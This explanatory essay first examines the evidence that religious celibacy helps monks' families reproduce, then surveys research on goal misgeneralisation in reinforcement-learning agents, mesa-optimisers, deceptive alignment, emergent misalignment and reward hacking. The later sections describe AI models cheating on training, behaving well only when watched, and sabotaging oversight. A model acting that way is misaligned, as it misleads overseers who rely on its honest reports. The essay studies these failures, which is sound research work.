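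Having a monk brother is a big advantage when few rivals have one, but the advantage shrinks as monks become more common. The reproductive loss from becoming a monk also grows, because a man who stays in the competition faces fewer rivals. If x is the share of men who are monks, this loss in the model is c = 1/(1 − x).

In an invented example, a man's competitiveness is 1 + √x, where x is now the share of his own brothers who are monks. The model assumes that families have many sons, so this share can take any value. The benefit b is the rate at which competitiveness rises with x, divided by its present level. When one man in nine is a monk, competitiveness is 4/3 and rises at a rate of 1.5, so b = 1.125. The corresponding loss is 1/(1 − 1/9), which is also 1.125. Parents therefore gain by making more sons monks until one in nine is a monk, and lose by making more after that.

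Boys who decided for themselves would stop becoming monks much earlier. Leaving aside other relatives in the village, a boy gains only while b is more than 2c. That stops being true at one monk in 25, where b is about 2.08 and c about 1.04. The exact shares depend on the formula for competitiveness, but Micheletti and colleagues proved that parents in their model always favour more monks than boys do.

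### When half a farm is worth less than half

The elder brother has a stronger interest in the monk's celibacy than their parents do. *Crusaders, monks and family fortunes*, by Tureček, Fořt and Flegr, presents a model designed mainly to explain why gay men tend to have more older brothers. In the model, the elder of two brothers takes all the property and the younger has no children. The elder brother gains if his extra children number more than half of those the younger gives up. The parents gain only if the extra children outnumber those given up, and the younger brother gains only if there are more than twice as many.

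Suppose that a man with the whole of a family's farm can raise four children, and that the brothers' only alternative is to split it equally. The outcome depends on how many children a man can raise on half. (These figures are invented, and each brother counts a nephew or niece as half a child of his own.)

| Children raised on half the farm | Elder brother | Parents | Younger brother |
|---|---|---|---|
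| 2.5 | gains from a monk | lose | loses |
| 1.5 | gains | gain | loses |
| 1 | gains | gain | gains |

In the middle row, the parents have three grandchildren if the sons split the farm and both marry, and four if the younger son becomes a monk. If the younger son counts each of his brother's children as half of one of his own, his total is 2.25 if he marries (1.5 plus half of 1.5) but only 2 if he becomes a monk (half of 4).

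Parents therefore gain grandchildren by making one son a monk only if half a farm supports fewer than half as many children as a whole one. This could happen if a man with half a herd can't afford to marry, or if a small plot can't feed a family. Where each extra field supports fewer additional children than the one before, parents have the most grandchildren if they divide the land equally, although the elder brother may still prefer to inherit all of it.

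### Is 1.75 times enough?

A year after the Gansu research appeared, von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, argued that its figures supported the opposite conclusion. If both sons in a family marry, together they have twice as many children as the average man. If one becomes a monk, his brother has only 1.75 times the average. A family with three sons would gain, because the two who marry would together have 3.5 times the average, against 3 times if all three married. But few families have three sons under a limit of three children. Von Pein and colleagues also pointed out that the model requires the benefit to exceed the loss from the monk's celibacy, whereas Micheletti and colleagues had shown only a benefit.

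In their reply, *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) narrowed the comparison to 134 first-born men who each had exactly one younger brother. Those whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as those whose brother was a layman. They also rejected the assumption that each lay son would have an average number of children. Among laymen with brothers, first-borns had 1.08 children on average and younger brothers had 0.45.

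With these figures, two lay sons would have 1.08 + 0.45 = 1.53 children between them. A first-born whose brother became a monk would therefore need only about 1.42 times as many children as he would otherwise have had (1.53 / 1.08) to make up for the loss. The estimate of 1.59 is above that, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.12 to 2.27, so the true figure could easily be below 1.42.

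The break-even point is probably too low as well. The sample included men born as late as 2000, who were about seventeen at the time of the survey, so some of the difference between 0.45 and 1.08 must be because many younger brothers hadn't had their children yet. If they went on to average 0.8 children, the first-born would need about 1.74 times as many children to make up for a monk. The figure of 1.08 also seems to include first-borns who had monk brothers. Without them, the baseline would be lower and the break-even point even higher.

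### Counting grandchildren again

The comparison of fathers should avoid this problem because it counts grandchildren directly. But von Pein and colleagues noticed that its comparison group included men with only one son. First-borns rarely become monks, so these men were unlikely ever to have a monk son, and they might differ from other fathers in ways that affected their number of grandchildren. Von Pein and colleagues thought the difference was that these men had more daughters, which would matter because women in the sample seemed to have about half as many children as men. In fact, women averaged 1.64 children and men 1.53, but von Pein and colleagues still had good reason to ask for a comparison of only fathers with at least two sons.

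When Micheletti and colleagues did so, 236 men remained. Those with a monk son had about 14% more grandchildren than those without, nearly the same difference as among all fathers (coefficients of 0.132 and 0.141). But with so few men, the result was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.361) and is compatible with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to 51% more.

Micheletti and colleagues noted that their theory doesn't always predict an advantage for monks' fathers. If parents have already sent as many sons to the monastery as is advantageous, b equals c, and fathers with and without monk sons should do equally well. They think this may be the case in Gansu, where the practice quickly recovered after the monasteries reopened. The reasoning is correct, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because only a clear loss for monks' fathers would count against it.

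The data on fathers give some evidence against a large loss of grandchildren. A man might have two sons and a daughter who would each give him the same number of grandchildren. If one son became a monk and nothing made up for the loss, the man would have a third fewer grandchildren, and the confidence interval excludes a loss that big. But the expected loss would be smaller if younger sons have few children anyway or if the man has several daughters, and the data could not exclude a loss of that size.

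The family trees may also be incomplete. In the original analysis of all fathers, men with three or more children had about 9% fewer recorded grandchildren than men with one child, which is hard to believe. Only 236 of the 2,269 fathers had two or more recorded sons, although many had started their families before the three-child limit. The researchers asked household heads about their parents, siblings, children and grandchildren, but don't mention asking about nieces and nephews, so some of a dead man's grandchildren may be missing. They also counted monks as members of the households they came from, even though the monks lived in monasteries. If they missed lay sons who had moved out more often than they missed monks, the comparisons could be badly distorted.

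Some other apparent errors have innocent explanations. Von Pein and colleagues found that 31 men without brothers were missing from an analysis restricted to "first born sons". Micheletti, Ge and colleagues explained in *Correction to* (2023) that they had meant first-born children, so the missing men probably had older sisters. They also replaced some impossible averages for women's age at first birth with new estimates of 20.9 years for women with a monk brother-in-law and 23.4 for other women. In their reply, they added that women with a monk brother-in-law had 1.24 times as many children.

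Outsiders can't settle the remaining questions, because the public data leave out several variables. The researchers withheld them because they had assured ethics committees that nobody could be identified from the data, and the full data would make 43% of the grandfathers identifiable.

The association between having a monk brother and having more children has held in every check so far. It is plausible but unproven that the family as a whole gains. It is also uncertain whether monks cause the difference, since families that send a son to the monastery may differ from their neighbours in ways the survey didn't record.

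### Where do monasteries appear?

If families use celibacy to reduce competition between siblings, it should be more common where that competition is severe. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) tested this with ethnographic records of 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Ruth Mace also worked on the Gansu research. The researchers expected to find celibacy where families pass on land and where marriages require large payments. They also expected more monks where the groom's family pays, since each son's marriage is then expensive, and more nuns where the bride's family provides a dowry.

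The table gives their main results. An odds ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles the odds of celibacy. The last column gives the probability, according to their statistical models, that the effect is in the predicted direction.

| Outcome and predicted condition | Odds ratio | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Any celibacy: fewer wives per husband | 3.4 | over 99% |
| Any celibacy: inherited land | 1.6 | 89% |
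| Any celibacy: large marriage payments | 1.2 | 67% |
| Monks: groom's family pays | 1.9 | 93% |
| Monks: sons inherit | 1.8 | 90% |
| Monks: men may have several wives | 1.3 | 76% |
| Nuns: monogamy, or several husbands | 1.6 | 88% |
| Nuns: bride's family pays | 1.3 | 76% |

The top row, the only strong result, compares the two ends of a scale that runs from polygyny (several wives), through monogamy, to polyandry (several husbands). For every other row, the 90% interval includes the possibility of no effect. When Šaffa and colleagues looked only at Europe and Asia, where most societies with celibacy are, large marriage payments made no difference to whether celibacy existed. The effect of inheritance by sons shrank, but the effect of dowry on nuns grew.

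They also used their models to simulate Buddhist and Christian societies, and reported many highly significant differences between the simulated groups. These differences add little evidence, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant in a large enough simulation.

All the effects are in the direction the theory predicts, which is encouraging. But the analysis of monks and nuns rests on only 44 societies, and 21 of the societies with celibates had both monks and nuns. Religion accounted for about twice as much of the variation in whether a society had celibates as shared ancestry (measured by language) did. Buddhist and Christian societies produced most of the pattern.

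In early twentieth-century Mongolia, where grooms' families paid for brides and men could have several wives, up to 40% of men became monks. In a Korean province where brides received large dowries, nunneries outnumbered monasteries by three to one. However, many African societies have both polygyny and payments by the groom's family but no monks. Šaffa and colleagues suggest that brothers competed less there because land was seldom scarce and families could breed more livestock. Hindu families often faced ruinous dowries but did not create convents, perhaps because some killed infant daughters instead. Both explanations are reasonable, but researchers proposed them after seeing the exceptions and would need other data to test them.

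Even a perfect correlation would not show that celibacy helps a monk's family to reproduce, because nobody counted births in these societies or measured competition between siblings. The results fit a family strategy, but they also fit the simpler explanation that people who can't afford to marry find monasteries attractive, which doesn't require their relatives to gain anything.

### Priests and nuns in Europe

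European records have the same weakness. Micheletti and colleagues cite genealogies of the medieval and early modern nobility in which higher-ranking families sent more of their children into religious careers. In a comparison of two French noble families, the lineage with more celibates seemed more likely to persist, but we can't conclude much from two families.

Ireland is a closer parallel to Gansu. Census records show that priests in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries tended to come from families that owned land, and from larger and richer farms than average. A sample of 46 priests from County Limerick came from families with more sons than the national average but about as many daughters. This is what we would expect if sons entered the priesthood to avoid dividing a farm. If large Catholic families were also more devout, that would not explain why the priests' families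 had extra sons but not extra daughters.

In the United States today, by contrast, Catholic priests tend to come from larger but poorer families. Poor parents have little property to keep undivided, though they may still have trouble supporting many children. As Micheletti and colleagues say, none of the European research had shown that celibates' parents or siblings left more descendants.

### Do monks' older relatives live longer?

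A monk might also help his older relatives live longer. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, followed 713 Amdo Tibetans aged 50 or over for about seven years, during which 54 died. After adjusting for age, sex, wealth and other differences, they found that people in households with a monk had a 69% lower risk of dying at any given time.

That effect is suspiciously large. Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which religious activities reduced mortality by 13% among very old people in China and attending services reduced it by 44% among Danish women. The Tibetan survey did not record people's health at the start or their causes of death, and families with healthier members may have been better able to spare a son for the monastery.

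The researchers report that 4.2% of people in households with a monk died, compared with 9.5% in other households. But the sample of 713 included 47 monks, whom the researchers seem to have counted among the survivors. Without the monks, the 4.2% rises to about 5%, so the difference is smaller but doesn't disappear.

Even if monks lengthen their relatives' lives, the effect on reproduction is indirect, since most people over 50 will have no more children. Grandparents in another Amdo Tibetan population do much of the childcare, so keeping grandparents alive could help a family raise more children. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether families with longer-lived grandparents raised more children.

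### Whose reproduction counts?

Suppose the figures from the 2023 reply are right. A younger son who becomes a monk has 0.45 fewer children, and his elder brother has 0.59 × 1.08, or about 0.64, more. Their parents therefore gain about 0.64 − 0.45 = 0.19 grandchildren. But the monk's inclusive fitness falls by about 0.45 − 0.32 = 0.13, because his brother's extra children count toward it only half as much as his own would.

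In Gansu the parents usually win this conflict. They send boys to the monastery between the ages of seven and ten, with much celebration, and a monk who later leaves faces dishonour. The parents may have only religious reasons in mind. The theory requires only that people tend to keep practices that increase their number of descendants and abandon those that reduce it, whatever reasons they give.

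If the family does gain, the parents' decision to send a son away is not a misfire. The monk himself loses, but his compliance isn't clearly a misfire either. Children usually benefit from trusting their parents and wanting their approval, and parents have probably favoured some children over others for as long as there have been families. The monk's loss can therefore be explained without a change in conditions. He is like a reed warbler feeding a cuckoo, in that his normally useful responses serve another's reproduction, but unlike the warbler he is related to those who benefit.

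The parents' gain also depends on local conditions. Micheletti and colleagues expect brothers to compete less as better-paid work becomes available in nearby towns. A younger son who earns a wage can marry without a share of the herd, so by becoming a monk he would give up more children and his brother would gain fewer. Parents who kept sending sons to the monastery would then have fewer grandchildren, and the practice would count as a misfire. Šaffa and colleagues report that monasticism in Thailand declined in the 1960s after schooling became compulsory and jobs more plentiful. This fits the theory, although schools also gave boys other people to admire, which may have contributed to the decline.

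An adult who chooses celibacy in a rich country lives in conditions even less like those in Gansu. His brothers probably earn their own living, and the property he declines to inherit wouldn't enable them to have many more children. Unless he helps his relatives in some other way, his vow reduces the number of his parents' descendants as well as his own.

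## When does a trained agent keep its skill but pursue the wrong goal?

Misfires are much easier to demonstrate in machines than in people, because researchers know what they rewarded in training and can change one feature of a machine's surroundings and watch what it does. They can't repeat a monk's childhood with a different upbringing, or find out exactly what selection favoured in his ancestors. Most of the machine demonstrations below, however, come from small video games.

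The experiments mostly use reinforcement learning. A program, called an agent, acts in a simulated world and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the program so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The rule that assigns rewards is the reward function, and the agent's way of choosing actions is its policy. After training ends, the agent still follows its policy, but rewards no longer change it.

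### Rewards that agree in training

Suppose that engineers want an agent to find the door in a maze, and that every door in the training mazes happens to be red. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, use this example to compare two reward functions:

R = 1 if the agent reaches a door, and 0 otherwise

R′ = 1 if the agent reaches something red, and 0 otherwise

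| What the agent reaches | Occurs in training? | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | yes | 1 | 1 |
| Bare floor | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Blue door | no | 1 | 0 |
| Red object that isn't a door | no | 0 | 1 |

If the engineers had used R′ instead of R, the agent would have received the same reward at every step, and training with the same random choices would have produced exactly the same agent. So the rewards can't make the agent seek doors rather than red things. Which one it seeks depends on other influences, such as which feature the program learns more easily, and luck.

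An agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct score if training never includes a situation in which that goal and the intended one lead to different rewards. This differs from reward hacking, where a system exploits a flaw in the score.

### Losing a skill or misusing it

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows one agent failing both by losing its skill and by goal misgeneralisation. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost some for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow the partner.

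When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead gave it a partner that always chose a wrong order, it followed that partner expertly around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It scored far worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have ended near zero. It could observe the penalties, so it had the information it needed to stop following. Another team had built the agent to study how machines learn from demonstrations, and nobody had designed it to fail this way.

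Shah and colleagues add to the definition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new situation. Otherwise, its failure is only a lack of skill. The third question of the misfire test, whether a better alternative was available, has the same purpose.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known case uses CoinRun, a simple game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2018 to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin at the far right. In the 2018 version, the coin is the only source of reward.

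In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 game levels in which a coin was always beside the right-hand wall. When they put the coin in random places that the agents could reach, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment over 50,000 levels with a moved coin. Their agent collected the coin 59.13% of the time. A crude policy of moving right with random jumps collected it 55.50% of the time, because the coin often lay in the way. Armstrong and colleagues thought the trained agent did slightly better because it was less likely to die or get stuck. They also saw the trained agent reach the right-hand wall and jump there endlessly with the coin in plain view behind it.

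A fairer comparison uses the same trained agent and hides the coin from it. When Shah and colleagues tried this, the agent earned almost the same reward as before, so it was mostly hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues found in a similar comparison that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent blind to it would have, so seeing the coin may have affected its behavior somewhat.

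Langosco and colleagues' agents were much more likely to pursue the coin in the test if it had been placed randomly in just 2% of their training levels, and more variety in training helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents that had seen coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

### Colours, keys and shields

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Its training gave it no reason to prefer colour to shape, so choosing the gem was a failure only if the designers wanted it to seek lines.

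In another game, the agent earned reward by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was useful. Test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. Sometimes it tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it had. This resembles Hillard Kaplan's account of modern parents, in which they keep striving for wealth after it stops bringing them more descendants.

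The right and wrong goals need not earn exactly the same reward in training. Shah and colleagues had agents collect apples while monsters chased them. Shields gave no reward, but each protected the agent from one attack. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them and learned to gather shields. In 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Their training did contain evidence about the right goal, since they had earned reward for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had also experienced safe periods, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

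These are early results, and in most of them the researchers chose the training and test conditions to produce the failure. They show that the failure can happen but, as Shah and colleagues point out, give little evidence of how often it would happen in systems not set up to fail.

### How much variety is enough?

A few training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one may not be enough, because training rarely finds the best possible policy. Suppose an agent scores 1 when it succeeds at a level and 0 when it fails, and the wrong goal leads to failure in 1% of training levels. An agent with the wrong goal then averages 0.99. If training tends to stop once an agent is within 0.02 of the best score, it may stop without correcting the goal.

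In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a general condition under which a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass training. Suppose that rewards are scaled to run from 0 to 1, that a share α of the training levels can separate the two goals, and that training may stop once a policy scores within ε of the best score. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that pursues the wrong goal scores well enough for training to stop. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy.

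In one simulated maze game, a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced mice that sought the corner instead of the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of levels. In a second game, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough to teach the mice to seek the cheese. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule, and Langosco and colleagues hadn't tried smaller shares.

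Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. A corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and about 1 when it is elsewhere. Selecting for high regret therefore keeps bringing back the rare levels that expose the mistake. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret also comes within ε of the best average score on any mixture of the levels.

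In the corner game, every regret-based method worked when 1% of levels were informative, and the best one worked in all three games even at 0.001%. But that method used an exact calculation of the best possible score, which engineers usually don't have. When it had to estimate the best score from experience, it did worse than ordinary training in a game of keys and chests. Engineers must also be able to produce the unusual situations and assign the right reward in them. For example, these methods can't reveal a problem with blue doors if nobody thinks to include one and the procedure can't generate one.

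### Earlier goals leave traces

Another approach is to predict which goal an agent will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Some trained on one object, and others on two objects in succession. Language models also go through several stages of training, which partly motivated the study. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

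Each of the 108 agents ranked the objects fairly consistently, even though training had never required a choice between them. Brown and Young gave every object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape mostly mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the yellow gem to the line, so it is risky to assume that one kind of feature will always matter more.

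Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. In a simplified version with invented numbers, training raises the target's features equally until the target is worth 6. After training on a red cross, red and cross are worth 3 each. If the target then becomes a red diamond, red already contributes 3, so training adds only 1.5 to red and 1.5 to diamond. Cross is still worth 3. Given a choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond, this agent would pick the cross about 82% of the time, although its latest training was on red diamonds.

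The full model also allows some features to gain value faster than others, and it predicted how agents would behave after kinds of training that the researchers had not used to fit it. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than this example suggests. Brown and Young used only one kind of network, in one kind of maze, and trained one agent for each sequence.

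### Learned habits and learned searches

An agent that always moves right doesn't have to represent a destination or compare routes to it. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well by a standard represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, because its designer already searched for a design that works.

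A mesa-optimiser is a learned system that is itself an optimiser in this sense. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta".) The base objective is the standard used in training, and the mesa-objective is the standard the learned system uses in its own search. Training affects the mesa-objective only through the results it produces during training, so the two objectives may diverge afterwards. Inner alignment is the problem of getting them to match. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that matches what the designers want.

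Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an illustration, with inclusive fitness as the base objective and human brains as mesa-optimisers that have objectives of their own. They count brains as optimisers because brains make plans, whereas plants only carry out inherited rules. They give the decision not to have children as a possible example of a mismatch between the two objectives. They warn in a footnote that the analogy would not survive close scrutiny, and the monk's case shows one reason why, since his decision to have no children might still help his family reproduce.

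Scott Alexander's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) explains the idea for a general audience. Alexander writes that evolution gave him hunger, but he had to work out for himself that opening the fridge and eating some cheese would satisfy it. An insect that mates with anything bearing a red dot does no such reasoning. Like Dawkins's couple on the pill, Alexander knows why he has a sex drive, but knowing this doesn't change what he wants.

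His invented example of a strawberry-picking robot shows why the difference between a habit and a search matters. The robot is trained to put strawberries in a metal bucket on sunny days, when the bucket gleams, but it learns to throw them at the brightest thing around. In the evening, it throws them at a streetlight. If the robot has only a habit, programmers who test it at night will see the mistake and can train it away. A robot that planned ahead and understood that it was being tested might put the strawberries in the bucket until nobody was watching. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment.

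The game experiments can be explained without a search of this kind, because a learned habit is enough to make an agent run past coins, follow a bad partner or hoard keys. Langosco and colleagues say their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimisation, and Shah and colleagues don't assume it. The consistent rankings that Brown and Young found could also come from a network that steers more strongly towards some features than others. The games offer no direct evidence of deceptive alignment, which requires a system to have a goal that extends beyond the test, understand how training would change it, and choose its behaviour accordingly. When Alexander wrote in 2022, he knew of no full mesa-optimiser.

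A wrong goal could also have larger effects in an agent that searches, even without deception, because the agent can find new ways to reach that goal. People invented contraception, for example, while a mayfly can only respond to the shiny surfaces it meets.

Engineers can also write the search themselves and have the system learn only the goal. In an example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns how to score flights from the ones Alice books, then picks the flight with the highest score. Alice twice chooses a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. Her real scores are −1 per unit of price, −5 per stop and −3 for flying at night, but scores of +1, −5 and +2 would lead to the same two choices. An assistant that learned the second set would book her expensive night flights.

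### Is "goal" the right word?

A reflex for staying upright explains much of what moths do around lamps, though people long described them as attracted to the light. Saying that an agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level may be the same mistake. Shah and colleagues try to avoid it with a modest definition, under which behaviour is consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well. The agent need not represent the goal or want anything.

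That definition needs some limit, because any object can be said to pursue the goal of behaving exactly as it does. Langosco and colleagues set one by comparing two explanations of an agent's path. In one, the agent is heading for some destination, and in the other, it reacts by fixed rules to whatever is in front of it. They tried this on paths they had constructed themselves in a small grid. The calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that the agent was heading somewhere when its path led to the target's old location, and about 7% when it wandered at random unless it stumbled on a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds, so it has not settled what the CoinRun agent was doing.

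*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) traces this method to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that whether a system has goals depends on how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming it has them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, 2024) turned this idea into a formal measure. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no objective measure is possible, because tests of behaviour depend on what the tester assumes a goal to be, and tests of a system's internal states depend on how the tester interprets them. The definition of the failure is also loose because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, Langosco and colleagues never specified how low a reward must be to count as low.

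These objections don't cast doubt on what the agents did, but they matter for predicting what an agent will do next, because several goals usually fit the same behaviour. For example, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the CoinRun agent as having learned to "go to the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues tested something close to this by building levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall. If it had been trying to reach the wall, it should have stopped there or turned back. In all 114 cases it went through and kept moving right.

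The agent also had a critic, a second trained part that estimated how much reward was still to come. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not there was a coin. So the critic had learned to value the wall, and the part that chose the actions had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin.

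## What do language models do outside the situations they were trained on?

The CoinRun agent learned one small game, so it could go wrong in only a few ways. A language model can respond to almost any text, and much of what people ask it differs from anything in its training. On those requests, the model may lose its skill or apply it to the wrong goal, as the game agents did.

### How engineers train a language model

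In the first of several training stages, a language model processes an enormous amount of text and gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. If the model gave that token a probability of p, its error is −ln p, which is about 1.39 when p is 0.25 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. To predict well, the model needs to use clues about who is writing, since a medical textbook and a fraudulent email continue differently.

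A model at this stage continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Engineers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which a person or program scores the model's answers. If the task is to write code, the scorer may just run tests. The finished model normally answers as a helpful assistant, although its first stage of training included text by many people who were less helpful.

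### Unfamiliar games

Language models can succeed at some new tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

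Both scores come from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games and determines what the model can carry over from one move to the next. With another harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

Some of the earlier failures came more from the harness than from the models. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. OpenAI benefits from this explanation, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support it.

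The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world. They are still strong evidence that a model can learn to do well in situations nobody trained it on, but they don't show what a model will do with its skills when its trainers have given it a bad example.

### Insecure code and bad advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and gave no warning. When they then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money, or called for the end of humanity (recounted in Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). This spread of bad behaviour beyond the narrow kind a model was trained on is called emergent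 misalignment.

Most answers were still acceptable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley's team originally found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither kind of training made the models broadly misaligned.

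Researchers at OpenAI found that the effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice.

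Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written example, so the rewards alone seem unlikely to have taught the model every detail of its new behaviour. The model could probably already produce much of that behaviour because of its earlier training.

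The effect varies greatly between models. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions from the subject on which they had trained the model. For each behaviour, they calculated

(rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A model that deceives in 50% of answers before fine-tuning and 75% afterwards would score 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets ran from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B down to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and bigger models were not clearly safer or more vulnerable.

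Both ends of that range are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have come from incompetence. Qwen may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual network. The eight original questions are the best-known test for emergent misalignment, but they can miss harmful changes. When Domingues and colleagues put them to the models trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00, although those models had become more discriminatory.

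### From cheating to wider misbehaviour

In these experiments, researchers deliberately supplied bad examples or rewarded bad answers. Reward hacking can arise without either, because a model may discover a flaw in the scoring by itself. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). Models that learned to cheat on their training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Production RL (reinforcement learning) is the kind the company uses to train models it releases, which makes the result more relevant to real systems than results from training on deliberately insecure code.

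MacDiarmid's team also tried to correct a misaligned model by training it further on human feedback. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model remained misaligned in some contexts.

Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found a narrower effect. Models became more deceptive and sabotaged oversight more, but they did not become broadly misaligned. The main measure counted only answers that showed malice towards people or promoted illegal or unethical acts, so whether cheating spreads to other behaviour depends partly on which behaviours researchers count. Even the narrower result is worrying, because engineers need honest reports from a model to discover that it has been cheating.

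### Harmless examples

Fine-tuning can cause misaligned behavior even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions about art, music and literature, with answers that expressed unusual tastes. For example, when asked what music it liked, the assistant in the training data named out-of-tune recorder solos. The fine-tuned model gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but a model trained on popular tastes did not.

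Domingues and colleagues mention two similar results. In one, the training examples were scatological but harmless. In the other, from Betley and colleagues' December 2025 paper *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, the examples were facts that implied a particular persona. Each example was innocuous by itself, and the trouble came from what the examples had in common, so a developer who checked them one at a time would find nothing to remove.

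### What sort of writer would produce this?

The most popular explanation is that fine-tuning on insecure code given without a warning makes the model more likely to write as a careless or malicious character would, and that character also gives bad advice about money. In the first stage of training, the model learned to use clues about the writer, and someone who hands over such code is probably careless or malicious. Nadaf contrasts this with a second explanation, in which the bad behaviour spreads as a side effect of optimisation. The adjustments that make insecure code more likely also happen to alter unrelated behaviour, and no character is involved.

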